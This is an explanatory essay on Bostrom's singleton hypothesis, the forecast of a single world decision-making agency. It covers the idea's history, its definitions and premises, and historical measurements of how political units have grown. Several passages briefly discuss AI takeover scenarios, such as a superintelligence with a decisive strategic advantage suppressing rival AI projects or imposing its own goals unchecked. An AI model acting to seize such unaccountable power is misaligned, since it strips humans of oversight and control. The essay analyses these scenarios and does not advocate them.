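# The singleton hypothesis: will technological development end in a single world decision-maker?

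## What does the singleton hypothesis claim, and where does it come from?

The singleton hypothesis is the prediction that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in the late 1990s and gave the hypothesis its usual wording in a short 2005 paper. The most familiar kind of singleton is a world government, meaning a government with a monopoly of legitimate force over all of humanity, but the term also covers a dominant machine intelligence or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else.

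No singleton exists today. The world has nearly two hundred states and no authority above them that can compel them. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, but they don't mean chaos, since states under anarchy still trade, sign treaties and mostly keep them. A world is multipolar if it has two or more independent powers at the top level and none can overrule the others. Bostrom predicts that today's multipolar world will end.

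In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom called the truth of the hypothesis an open question but judged it "more likely true than not", without giving a specific probability. The hypothesis has no deadline, so a thousand more years of rival states would not refute it. Only some other permanent outcome, such as extinction, could. The hypothesis is about "Earth-originating intelligent life", not just humanity, so a singleton of machines, or of whatever humans turn into, would satisfy it just as a world parliament would.

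### How the idea developed

Bostrom's early versions of the hypothesis were bolder. At the London School of Economics in the 1990s, he was trying to explain why astronomers see no trace of alien civilisations, and one possible answer was that all sufficiently advanced cultures end up alike. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, named this the strong convergence hypothesis. He thought the likeliest cause was superhuman AI. If there is a sound reason against colonising space indiscriminately, every such AI might discover it, and would then either hold power itself or persuade those who did. The paper also proposed the track hypothesis, that civilisations at roughly the human level have only one or a few long-run courses open to them and seldom leave the one they are on. Bostrom's illustration, which he called "somewhat ludicrous", was a world in which one of two zealous religions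 always arises, then uses drugs and brain implants to hold its followers and win converts until it dominates the Earth.

Bostrom was using the term "singleton" by September 1998. The economist Robin Hanson had collected comments on the "singularity", the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge's name for the upheaval that greater-than-human intelligence would bring. The debate then opened to anyone on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology, as Hanson (1998) recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In a post there titled *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, Bostrom (1998) defined a singleton as "a power which does not face any external competition" and stated a "singleton thesis" that "a permanent singleton will form in the non-distant future". The 2005 wording drops both "permanent" and "non-distant", which makes the claim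 much easier to believe but much harder to test.

Two months later the thesis had become the "singleton hypothesis". In a second post of 1998, Bostrom said he was still looking for a really good definition, and explained that a singleton could contain many independent minds. The essential point was that the world as a whole would not waste its resources on internal races. He left open what goals those resources would serve. Peter McCluskey, another member of the list, thought "noncoercive world government" was a fitting name for this and noted how odd the phrase sounded. Bostrom replied by imagining a population of uploads, minds copied from brains into computers, in a system that made it physically impossible for them to injure or rob one another.

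Bostrom later described the 2005 paper as a write-up of informal remarks published in 2002. The singleton also appeared that year in an eleven-step argument about evolution at the end of *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a paper on human extinction. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them would be fast. Those that spent resources on unproductive "hobbies", a category that might cover much of what people value, would lose out to those that did nothing but compete. A society could tax the pure competitors to protect the hobbyists, but it would then fall behind a society that did not. Only a world with a single independent agent at the top could maintain this protection. Bostrom again called it "an open question" whether such an agent would ever form.

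Bostrom (2004) developed these steps into a full argument in *The Future of Human Evolution*, which had circulated in draft since May 2001. In one scenario, uploads outsource one mental function after another to specialised modules, until nobody in a rich and busy economy is conscious. The argument is about what a singleton would be good for, and it is conditional, because Bostrom did not claim that evolution would go wrong. He gave a separate, historical reason to expect a singleton, which is that the long-term trend is towards wider coordination and political integration, and the logical end of that trend, if it continues, is a singleton.

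*What is a Singleton?*, published in a philosophy journal in 2006, brought the two lines of thought together. Its case for the hypothesis takes up barely a page. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the concept its largest audience and made AI central to it. The main route to a singleton in the book is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. The first project to build a superintelligent machine might gain such a lead.

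### What Bostrom took from Robert Wright

Bostrom cited one book for the historical trend, *Nonzero: The Logic of Human Destiny* (2000), by the journalist Robert Wright. The title refers to what game theory calls non-zero-sum games, in which both sides can gain, as traders do, or both can lose, unlike zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. According to a Carnegie Endowment summary of a talk by Wright (2001), more complex activities require more cooperation, and wider cooperation in turn makes societies more complex. On this view, globalisation was "in the cards" all along.

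Wright's prediction differs somewhat from Bostrom's, however. According to *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, a review in The Wilson Quarterly, the process Wright describes leads to "some form of global governance" for problems such as disease, terrorism and environmental destruction, and he did not build the theory to argue for world government. Global governance usually means that states and other bodies manage shared problems together without a central power to coerce them, and a good deal of it already exists. Wright's trend could therefore continue for centuries, adding treaties and agencies, without producing a body able to overrule the United States or China. The trend toward more cooperation does not by itself establish Bostrom's further claim that a single decision-maker will emerge.

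Bostrom based his picture of what might be lost without a singleton on Hanson's model of a race to colonise space, in which competitors burn up resources that all of them could have used. The idea that one breakthrough could put a single actor beyond challenge draws on *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler's book on molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom).

### Predicting a singleton and wanting one

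Bostrom separated the question of whether a singleton is likely from the question of whether one would be desirable, and he wrote that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral".

The case for wanting a singleton rests on global coordination problems, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and all end up worse off. Arms races are the standard example. Bostrom added the colonisation race, the evolutionary trap, and the danger that one state or small group would use a technological breakthrough to harm or dispossess everyone else. The case against includes the risk of a bad singleton. When a single state stagnates or turns cruel, its rivals may outcompete or invade it, its people may emigrate, and happier countries nearby may inspire a revolution. None of this can happen under a bad singleton. Some kinds of singleton would also be heavily bureaucratic, and trying to create one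 by force against powerful opponents could itself be a disaster. The 2004 chapter ends without a recommendation. Even if only a singleton could avert the worst outcome, Bostrom treated what to promote now as a separate question, because a singleton might also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

Whether a singleton would be desirable can affect how likely one is to arise. If only a singleton can solve certain problems, and those problems become harder to ignore, public support for one may grow. A catastrophe could speed this up. Bostrom pointed out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars. Conversely, if a singleton's disadvantages would outweigh its benefits, "enlightened resistance" could make one less likely.

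This link is weaker than it looks, because needing a singleton does not guarantee that one will form. Agreeing to create one is itself a global coordination problem, so a world that handles such problems badly enough to need a singleton may also be bad at creating one. The two historical examples support the link only in part, since the worst wars on record produced two organisations but neither could give orders to a great power.

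### Other published forecasts

Bostrom's judgment that the hypothesis is "more likely true than not" covers singletons of every kind. The best-known forecast of world government is from the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt, who in 2003 called it "inevitable" that a single state will one day hold the sole right to use force anywhere on Earth. His argument is based on the struggle for recognition under anarchy, not on evolution among uploads. The 2007 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes Wendt as "somewhat of an outlier" in a field that had mostly moved on to global governance. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, takes a warmer view and treats Wendt's claim as one sign that the idea was returning to mainstream scholarship.

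These forecasts concern different outcomes. A secure world state would be a singleton unless there were independent colonies in space, but a singleton need not be a state. Someone could therefore agree with Bostrom and still think world government unlikely.

### The argument in five premises

Bostrom never set the case out as a proof. Anyone who rebuilds it step by step needs something like the following.

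1. Political units have grown over history and will go on growing.
2. At least one route to unity, whether conquest, agreement or shared values, stays open.
3. New technology helps unification more than it hinders it.
4. A singleton would last once it had formed.
5. No other permanent outcome comes first.

Premise 1 is the extrapolation from the history of polities, which are independent political units of any kind, from a band or chiefdom to an empire or state. Bostrom's series runs from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to multinational organisations and regional alliances. The last two differ in kind from the earlier ones, because a nation state absorbs the cities inside it, whereas the members of an alliance remain independent. The series therefore continues past the nation state only if cooperation between polities counts as growth of polities.

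The second premise can hold even if the first fails, because one breakthrough could unite a world whose states had been getting smaller for centuries. The premise requires only that unification always remain possible, and the word "eventually" allows unlimited time for it to happen. How much that time raises the likelihood of unification depends on whether the chance in any given period holds steady or shrinks towards zero.

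Bostrom suggested that better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI might all help a singleton to form, while cryptography might hinder the kinds that depend on strong central control. AI could outweigh the rest. The usual concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work at least as well and as cheaply as people. AGI might set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. In 2002, Bostrom described the same loop with an uploaded human mind. The mind is enhanced and works out how to make itself smarter, and the smarter version is even better at this. If the process is sudden, one mind becomes superhuman while everyone else remains roughly human. A slower process would give rivals time to catch up, and might leave several powers stronger but no closer to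 uniting.

Taken literally, the 2005 wording does not require premise 4. A world empire that collapsed within ten years would make the hypothesis true, even though the world would then become multipolar again and its long-term future would remain largely undecided. The stronger 1998 claim, that the singleton will be permanent, does need the premise. In 2005 Bostrom wrote only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges before they grew.

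Premise 5 fails if humanity dies out first and leaves no intelligent successors, or if rival powers settle into a balance that nothing can upset. Bostrom thought there was a large risk of an existential disaster, meaning an event that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He called it "misguided" to set the probability below 25% and said the best estimate might be considerably higher. The chance of a singleton can still exceed one minus that probability, because several of the disasters on his list would themselves make the hypothesis true, including a repressive world government, a takeover by a single upload, and a badly programmed superintelligence that imposes its goals on everyone.

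## What counts as a singleton?

Bostrom defines a singleton by three conditions: it is a single agency at the top, it can prevent threats from inside or outside, and it effectively controls major features of its domain. He added a fourth condition, that no independent power lies within its reach. Several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were nearby.

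Bostrom's "agency" needs only "some kind of mechanism or decision procedure" for settling internal coordination problems, so it does not have to be a ruler or a cabinet. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, requires humanity to behave "roughly like a coherent agent". A singleton's inhabitants can disagree, compete and vote one another out of office, as in a democracy, provided that disputes that matter to the whole world end in one decision that binds everybody.

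The conditions on threats and control concern what the agency is able to do, so an agency that never taxed anyone could still qualify if it had the power to tax. The phrase "any threats" is best read as every threat that exists at the time, which means even a short-lived world empire could count. If the phrase also covered all future threats, no world order that ever fell to a challenger could have been a singleton. Bostrom can hardly have meant this, because he treated perpetual stability as only a possibility.

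The ability to tax is weak evidence of supremacy. A commenter on *Singleton*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, pointed out that the medieval Catholic Church took about a tenth of peasants' incomes in tithes while Europe's kingdoms kept fighting each other.

### Eight cases

The table applies the conditions to eight possible world orders, on the assumption that there are no independent space colonies.

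| World order | One agency at the top? | Can prevent all threats? | Controls major features? | No independent rival? | Singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World republic | Yes | If it can stop armed secession | Yes | Yes | Yes, if secure |
| World dictatorship | Yes | If it can stop coups and revolts | Yes | Yes | Yes, if secure |
| Dominant AI | Yes | If nobody can disable it or build a rival | Yes | Yes | Yes, if secure |
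| Stable alliance of great powers | If it has a binding way to settle disputes | If no member can defect | If members act together | If outsiders are too weak to matter | Borderline |
| United Nations | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hegemon with nuclear-armed rivals | No | No | In part | No | No |
| Two powers that deter each other | No | No | Each in its own sphere | No | No |
| Minimal enforcer | Yes | Yes | Yes, in reserve | Yes | Yes |

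When one AI is dominant, it may be unclear who the singleton is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's definition and describes how an actor with a decisive strategic advantage from superintelligence could forcibly stop every other AI programme. The singleton is the government or person who gives the AI its orders, or the AI itself if it acts on its own goals and nobody can stop it. The hypothesis is true in both cases, although the two worlds might be very different in other ways.

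Bostrom listed "a stable alliance of leading powers" among the possible forms of singleton. To count as stable, the alliance must have no outside competitors and must run its internal affairs so that no challenge to its constitution can arise. No existing alliance comes close, since members can leave. Bostrom imagined that more advanced beings might use mind-scanning and technology for controlling motivation to bind themselves permanently to an alliance and prove that they had done so. Without something of this kind, a world led by an alliance of great powers is still multipolar, even while those powers cooperate.

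The United Nations meets none of the conditions for a singleton. Its Security Council can issue binding decisions, but any of five states can veto them, and the organisation has no army of its own and no power to tax.

A hegemon, meaning a state far stronger than any other, might set the rules of world trade and still be unable to overrule a much poorer state with nuclear weapons. Assadi observes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that North Korea has about one-twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than one-twentieth of its political influence, because of its nuclear weapons and the artillery it has aimed at Seoul. A coalition with 5% of the world's output might have significant leverage over one with the other 95%. This could change quickly if only one nuclear power learned to block missiles. That power might then be able to conquer the world without any change in relative wealth.

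Two powers that deter each other do not form a singleton, even if they keep the peace for centuries and the result resembles a world under one authority. Neither can give the other an order, and the peace lasts only as long as both expect war to do them more harm than good.

At the opposite extreme, Bostrom described a superintelligent machine that is almost undetectable in daily life and acts only as a "subtle enforcer" of background conditions such as basic security. It might encourage diversity among its inhabitants if this served its goals. It still counts as a singleton because it keeps the power to step in if some development threatened its constitution.

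The same commenter on *Singleton* proposed a weaker version, a "non-sovereign singleton" that would deal only with threats to humanity's survival, such as research into microbes that could kill everyone. Its member countries might remain hostile or even go to war. Whether this is a singleton depends on whether it could stop a country at war from expelling its inspectors and starting the forbidden research. If it could not, it would be unable to prevent threats to its own authority. A body that could do so would have considerable power over sovereign states, and would be limited to survival threats only by choice.

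### Neighbouring concepts

Several writers have forecast or analysed something close to a singleton under another name, but their conclusions do not always apply to singletons. Wendt, in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, sets a standard close to Bostrom's. He follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence in a society. A world state could keep national armies and have no single head of government, but it would need a way to make binding decisions about the use of force, and the people controlling those armies could not act independently of each other. The main difference from a singleton is that a world state must be legitimate. Wendt does not count an organisation that rules solely through violence as a state, so a global tyranny that all its subjects regarded as illegitimate would be a singleton but not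 a world state.

In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) use a looser concept, defined by its effects. A world system of governance is a set of global political institutions that would significantly reduce the risk of war between states, have authority that the parties accept as legitimate for resolving their conflicts, and make international cooperation much easier. A world state would qualify, and so would a voluntary union of sovereign states "so richly intertwined that conflict is virtually impossible". Their model for such a union is the European Union.

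Jebari and Adler treat a peaceful union and a world state as equivalent because they want to know whether the risk of human extinction will fall, and either might lower it about as much. The two are very different for the singleton hypothesis. The European Union could not keep the United Kingdom from leaving in 2020. A world union on the same model might go a thousand years without war because no member wanted one, and still be unable to stop a member that changed its mind. Wendt also uses the European Union as a model, but he means a "completed" one, whose members would have given up the right to decide on war by themselves.

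Another of Jebari and Adler's examples is harder to classify. The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes a regime in which several separate authorities would all have to agree before anyone could use weapons of mass destruction. The aim is to restrain states while preserving deterrence, without concentrating power in one place. A system made only of vetoes can block actions but can't order any, so it has no agency at the top in Bostrom's sense. It would have one if the authorities could also make joint decisions and enforce them on each other.

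Jebari and Adler argue that some world system of governance is likely to emerge, but they take no position on its form. Their forecast could therefore come true without a singleton forming.

Assadi distinguishes world government from what he calls strong multilateral coordination. Both are ways to stop competition from pushing the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. A world government does this through its monopoly on force, while under multilateral coordination independent actors do it among themselves. One of his examples is the fishing community of Alanya, in Turkey, which set out to prevent overfishing in the 1970s. The fishers limited licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one spot every day so that everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers policed the scheme themselves, with no outside authority.

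Assadi describes a case that would count as a singleton, or at least come closer to being one. The International Atomic Energy Agency now helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it judges to be seeking a bomb. If global organisations of this kind could ever enforce their decisions directly, Assadi writes, they would have become a world government.

Assadi's unclear case is the United States between 1781 and 1789, under the Articles of Confederation. He cannot tell whether Weber's definition makes it one state or many, and he would have the same difficulty with a worldwide confederation of the same type. Under Bostrom's conditions, such a confederation would probably not be a singleton, although it would be much closer to one than the United Nations is. Congress had real power over territory, since it organised the western lands and could hear boundary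 disputes between states, but it could not levy taxes and had no reliable means of forcing a state to obey.

Cases like this suggest that the conditions come in degrees. Scheuerman (2018), in *Some Skepticism About World Government-Skepticism*, makes this argument about states, borrowing the term "stateness" from the political scientist J. P. Nettl. Stateness is a set of features, such as control over coercion, the capacity to tax and a bureaucracy, that real states have to varying degrees. If the same is true of singletons, a gradual unification might have no identifiable moment at which the hypothesis came true, whereas a sudden takeover would be easier to date.

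### Is the concept too broad?

The main conceptual objection is that the hypothesis is plausible because it covers so many different outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that a world republic, a world dictatorship, a dominant AI and a binding alliance each have a 15% chance of being the first singleton. The hypothesis then has a 60% chance of being true, which makes it "more likely true than not", even though each outcome is unlikely. Someone who learned only that the hypothesis was true would not know whether humans were free, enslaved or extinct.

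The breadth of the definition also makes it easy to misapply evidence. The growth of international courts may make a world republic more likely, but it has little bearing on whether an AI could seize control. An argument that makes one kind of singleton more likely raises the overall probability of a singleton by only the same amount, and perhaps by less if it makes another kind less likely.

Wendt saw the same danger in his own subject. He wrote that if he dropped the monopoly of force from his definition, the United Nations might already count as a world state, and his argument would become "easier but less interesting". Scheuerman similarly complains that scholars have stretched the term "global governance" to cover states, charities, private contracts and sometimes capitalism. He agrees with the sociologist Claus Offe that it is an "irredeemably overstretched concept".

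The term "singleton" excludes the present world, every past one, and several futures that might last a very long time, such as a permanent nuclear stand-off or a loose union of democracies. The word "agency" is the weak part of the definition, because Bostrom also counts a self-enforcing moral code, or separate cultures that have arrived at the same values, as possible singletons. If agreement alone were enough, without any procedure for making decisions, it would be hard to say what the requirement of a single agency ruled out.

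Bostrom replies that all singletons share one important property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. Intelligent species with this ability may, in the long run, develop very differently from species without it, and he thought this justified using a single word for such varied structures. On this view, the hypothesis predicts that the world will at some point be able to call off an arms race or control its own evolution, whoever is in charge.

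Commenters on *Singleton* disagreed about whether unity would bring this ability. One argued that a world government would turn conflicts between states into conflicts between factions, and that existing governments mishandle even predictable weather and earthquakes on known fault lines. Another replied that many countries manage the forests within their borders well, while fish, an international resource, are badly depleted. A third responded that a government can make one company responsible for each plot of forest, but fish need quotas, which even a single government would find hard to enforce.

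The definition answers part of this criticism, since a world government that could not contain its own factions would not be a singleton. But an agency can be perfectly secure and still handle a pandemic badly. A singleton by definition has the power to impose a solution, though it may lack the knowledge or the desire to find one.

If Assadi is right, a world without a singleton can also solve some coordination problems. States cut their use of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without any authority above them. Assadi also describes a world in which defence is so much easier than attack that each community could ignore competitive pressure and live as it liked. That world would avoid some of the worst coordination problems while remaining multipolar. Bostrom could classify very strong coordination as a singleton, but this would widen the concept again. His reply works best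 for the hardest problems, where one defector can ruin the outcome for everyone and a voluntary agreement is not enough.

### No date and no duration

The word "eventually" sets no deadline, so a singleton formed at any point in the future would prove the hypothesis. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom urged people who doubt that various radical technologies will arrive to ask whether they think the technologies are infeasible or only a long way off, and whether they would still have doubts if the timescale were 10,000 years. The same questions apply to doubts that a singleton will form.

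Some related forecasts do have dates. In 2003 Wendt guessed that a world state would form within about 200 years. Jebari and Adler expect that a world system of governance, if it is likely at all, will take a few centuries rather than a few millennia. They cite the growth of international institutions over the last fifty years and the rise in world trade from about 25% of global GDP in 1972 to about 63% in 2022. This evidence is weak support for a date and even weaker support for a singleton, because trade figures measure how much countries depend on one another, not whether anyone can overrule them.

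The hypothesis gives no date, so the only way to test it is to test the reasons for believing it. Wendt faced the same problem with his own theory and proposed three sources of evidence: the history of the international system, the histories of individual states as they formed, and computer simulations of rival powers. He accepted that none of them would be decisive for anyone still "inside history".

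The definition doesn't say how long a singleton must last, and this affects how much the hypothesis matters. Assadi points out that a world government could last a million years, break up into competing successors, and still have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth will remain habitable. Jebari and Adler need their system to be permanent, or at least very long-lasting, because a short truce would do little for humanity's long-term survival.

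Adding a date and a duration would make the claim riskier and more informative. A forecast that a singleton will form by 2300 and last for at least 10,000 years can't be more probable than Bostrom's version, and is probably much less so. It could be proved false as early as 2300, if no singleton had formed by then, but nobody could confirm it for at least 10,000 years.

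## Does the growth of political units over history point to a single one?

Bostrom's 2005 paper makes the historical argument in two sentences. Bostrom observes that people have organised at ever higher levels, from small bands to today's international bodies, and writes that extrapolating this trend "points to the creation of a singleton", but he gives no figures. Other scholars, most of them with no interest in singletons, have spent decades counting and measuring past political units. Their work shows how strong the trend is and what has been growing.

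### Fewer polities

The simplest measure is the number of independent political units. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro wrote in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970) that people lived in fully autonomous bands or villages for their first two million years. Villages began to combine into larger units only around 5000 BC, and the process then sped up. In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, Carneiro estimated that the number of independent units peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC, most of them single villages. By 2005 there were 193. He called the decline almost irresistible and said it would ultimately end in the political unification of the world.

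Nobody wrote down how many villages existed in 1500 BC, so the peak is a rough reconstruction. Carneiro's own 1978 estimate differs, with fewer than 200,000 polities around 9000 BC and a peak of 600,000 around 1000 BC. On either estimate, the number of polities rose for thousands of years before it fell, because villages kept growing and splitting. Egypt had been a single state for well over a thousand years when the number of polities worldwide began to fall.

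Carneiro attributes the drop to war in places where the losers can't leave. In 1953 he began fieldwork among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, who lived in one independent village of about 145 people. Their farming produced more per unit of land or labour than that of the Inca, whose empire had some ten million subjects, so a food surplus could not explain why states form. In the Amazon, a defeated village could clear a new patch of forest somewhere else. On the coast of Peru, desert, mountains and sea hemmed in the fertile valleys, and once a valley was full, a defeated village had to submit. On this account, political growth depends on local conditions, and some villages stayed independent for millennia because they lacked them. The theory also gives some support to the singleton hypothesis, since a defeated group can no longer move to free land anywhere on Earth.

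### Larger polities

In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997), the political scientist Rein Taagepera measured the size of polities instead. He extended to 1995 the growth curves for ancient empires that he had published in 1978 and 1979. To do this, he measured the coloured patches in historical atlases. He argued that no definition of a polity fits all of the last 5,000 years, but that historians mostly agree on which patches to draw. He compared the area of the patches with the world's dry land outside Antarctica, about 133 million square kilometres.

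The size of the largest polity rose in three jumps. Before about 3000 BC, no known polity was larger than 10,000 square kilometres. The unification of Egypt then produced one of about 250,000. The second jump came around 600 BC. No earlier polity had passed 1.1 million square kilometres, but Achaemenid Persia reached 5.5 million, partly because it used relay stations to speed up messages and found ways to delegate power to provincial governors without losing control of them. The third jump began sometime between 1600 and 1800, with the help of the compass and later the telegraph. It peaked in the 1920s, when the British Empire covered about 35 million square kilometres, more than a quarter of all land. Taagepera was less certain about this last jump, because the Mongols had already held 24 million. *How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) attributes all three jumps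 to faster messages.

The size of the largest polity reveals little about the rest of the world, so Taagepera also used the "effective number" of polities, a measure borrowed from the study of party systems. To calculate it, take each polity's share of the world's land (p), square it, add up the squares and divide one by the total:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Four polities with 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land give an effective number of 3.0, the same as three equal states. Because the shares are squared, small polities have little effect on the result. This helps in studying ancient history, where small polities are the hardest to trace.

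Before the first states, the effective number of political units may have been as high as a million. During the next 2,400 years it fell to about 10,000 when empires were strong. It then fell to about 30 under the Mongols and to 9 in 1925, but after decolonisation and the break-up of the Soviet Union it had risen to 24 in 1995. The figure of a million assumes that each band or village controlled about 100 square kilometres, and Taagepera thought the real value could be ten times lower. *More People and Yet Fewer States* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) starts from only "tens of thousands" of tribes and states.

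The 1925 low point partly reflects how Taagepera counts political units. He treats Canada and Australia as British until they joined the United Nations in 1945, although both had run their own domestic affairs for decades. Counting just these two separately would raise the effective number for 1925 from 9 to roughly 15.

Taagepera fitted an exponential curve to the series, which is the simplest model of change at a constant percentage rate. With t as the year AD, the result for area is

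N = 1300 e^(−0.0019t)

so the effective number halves about every 365 years. The fit is good for data of this kind (r² = 0.90), although single values stray from the curve by up to a factor of ten. The same calculation with shares of world population gives

N = 31 e^(−0.0008t)

which halves only about every 870 years and fits less well (r² = 0.68).

He expected the two curves to be linked. Large states tend to form where people already live, so population should be more concentrated than land. Both numbers must also reach 1 at the same time, because a state that rules all the land rules everyone on it. From this he derived a rule of thumb that the effective number by population should be about the square root of the number by area. The rule works fairly well over 5,000 years, but it did badly in 1995. The effective number by area was 24, so the rule predicted about 5 by population, but the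 actual number was 15.

### When the measures disagree

Measured by population, the world has made no lasting progress toward a single state for a very long time. The effective number of states, which gives more weight to larger ones, was already down to about 5 around AD 100, and Taagepera describes it as essentially stationary since then. Between the age of Han China and Rome and 1995, consolidation measured by land and consolidation measured by population moved in opposite directions.

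| Measure | Around AD 100–200 | 1995 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest polity's share of land | About 4.5% (Han China) | About 13% (Russia) | Towards unity |
| Effective number by area | Above 30, below 490 | 24 | Towards unity |
| Most populous polity's share of people | About 35% (China) | 21% (China) | Away from unity |
| Effective number by population | About 5 | 15 | Away from unity |

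The 35% is an estimate for AD 200 that covers the territory of present-day China, which differs somewhat from the Han empire's. The upper limit of 490 is calculated from Han China's share of land by treating every other polity as tiny.

The measures diverge because states gained most of their new land where few people lived. Russia took Siberia, and the British Empire took the Canadian tundra and the Australian desert. Meanwhile, population grew fastest outside the crowded river valleys where the early states had formed, so China's share of humanity shrank. The population series shows no trend towards a single state over the last 1,900 years.

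Taagepera calculated that the effective number of political units in 1975 was 10 by gross national product, compared with 14 by population and 21 by area. He considered estimates of output in the distant past too speculative to build a series from, so nobody can say whether output has become more or less concentrated over the whole 5,000 years.

The effective number has a further weakness as a measure for the singleton hypothesis, and it gets worse as the number approaches 1. Suppose one state held 91% of the world's land and another held 9%. The effective number would be about 1.2, which suggests the world is almost united, but if the smaller state had nuclear weapons, the larger one might be unable to give it orders. A plain count of independent states would avoid this problem, since it would still be two. However, a plain count gives Tuvalu the same weight as China, so it can rise or fall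 sharply when the balance of power has barely changed.

### Higher levels of organisation

Bostrom's wording refers to levels of organisation, and the most ambitious attempt to measure something like this uses Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological information. In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) picked 30 locations, three in each of ten world regions. They listed the polities that had controlled each location at hundred-year intervals, from the beginnings of farming up to 1800 or 1900 in most cases, which gave them 414 polities. They coded 51 variables and combined these into nine characteristics, including population, territory, layers of hierarchy, writing and money.

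The team then applied principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the single scale along which cases differ most. That scale captured 77% of the variation. A polity with a large territory usually had more ranks of officials, more kinds of written text and more sophisticated money. Scores generally rose over time, often in a sudden step after a long flat stretch, and sometimes fell a long way. The team took this pattern as a sign that something, probably competition between groups, was pushing complexity upwards. They also described a ratchet, in which keeping tools such as writing and coins after a state collapses may help a region to rebuild a large one. The part of Italy in their sample kept both after Rome fell.

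Critics led by Tosh objected that the study left out population density, and they distrusted how it filled in missing data, which affected about 3,700 of some 21,000 entries. Currie, Turchin and colleagues answered in *Reply to Tosh et al* that density is a poor sign of complexity, because a small, simple society with rich food sources can be densely populated. They added that their results held up when they varied how they handled missing data.

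*Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020), a later reanalysis, pointed out that the original analysis ignored the order of events. It found that the second most important scale, which captures only 6% of the variation, follows a regular curve as complexity rises. On average, polities first grow in population and territory. Growth in size then slows while writing, money and record-keeping improve, and after that size grows rapidly again. Polities in the Americas mostly did not follow the middle part of this path. Shin and colleagues concluded that growth isn't inevitable, since a society can get stuck below the point where it needs better ways to handle information. They also warned that the most complex societies may look alike only because Seshat's variables, chosen for pre-modern polities, have reached their maximum values.

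These thresholds fit the jumps in Taagepera's series, where each new scale of empire followed a better way of sending messages or supervising officials. The thresholds also make a smooth curve through those jumps a less reliable forecast. If the next increase in scale depends on some new capacity, the timing of the earlier jumps can't show when that capacity will arrive or whether it will be enough for a world state.

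Seshat provides little evidence about the last step, to a single polity, because it scores each polity separately. Two hundred states with law courts, bureaucracies and modern money would each score near the maximum on most of the nine characteristics, whether or not they ever united. Bostrom's sequence has a similar problem at its upper end, because the members of international bodies stay independent.

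### Can the trend be extrapolated?

Assadi takes the trend seriously and extends it to biology. Single cells came first, then simple multicellular organisms such as sponges, then animals with specialised organs, and then schools of fish and ant colonies. But he also observes that there have been many competing entities throughout both histories. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and no organism since the very beginning of life has included all the others. The record therefore supports two extrapolations, that units will keep growing until only one is left and that there will always be more than one.

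Assadi also partly answers his own objection. For most of history nobody had the technology to govern the world, so the absence of a world state is weak evidence about a future in which someone does. States of unprecedented size have also formed before. In 700 BC no state had ever controlled even 2% of the world's land, but within two centuries Persia controlled about 4%. This reply has become weaker since the telegraph made near-instant communication possible, because the one empire that used it to hold a quarter of the world has since broken up.

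The growth was also very uneven. The largest polity of the late 1100s, the Jurchen empire in northern China, covered 2.3 million square kilometres, less than half the area Persia had reached seventeen centuries earlier. About a hundred years later the Mongols held ten times as much. Carneiro's lecture gives one reason why large units break up. Conquerors often left defeated chiefs in office because it was convenient, and those chiefs looked for a chance to break away. This was happening in Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now Georgia, when a Spanish expedition visited in 1560. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia half a century later, reduced the danger by replacing the local chiefs with his own relatives.

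Collapses have interrupted the trend toward fewer political units, but they have become shallower over time. Before about 650 BC, the effective number of polities by area never fell below 8,000, even when empires were at their strongest. After 500 BC it never rose above 1,300, even when they were at their weakest, and since 1800 it has stayed below 30. Taagepera estimated that it would still be below 30 if Russia lost its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet became independent, and India lost Kashmir and the Sikh region. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* offers a way to understand this pattern, based on research into the growth of cities. Sizes stay near a ceiling until new conditions let one case exceed it, and others then catch up.

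Bostrom argues that a few decades of political setbacks, such as the rise in the number of states after 1945, are weak evidence about the long run. This seems right when political units are measured by area. The seventy years from 1925 to 1995 make up less than 2% of Taagepera's series, and the rise in the effective number of units from 9 to 24 is small compared with earlier reversals, which returned it to almost 1,000. When units are measured by population, however, consolidation has paused for nineteen centuries, which is too long for Bostrom's argument to explain.

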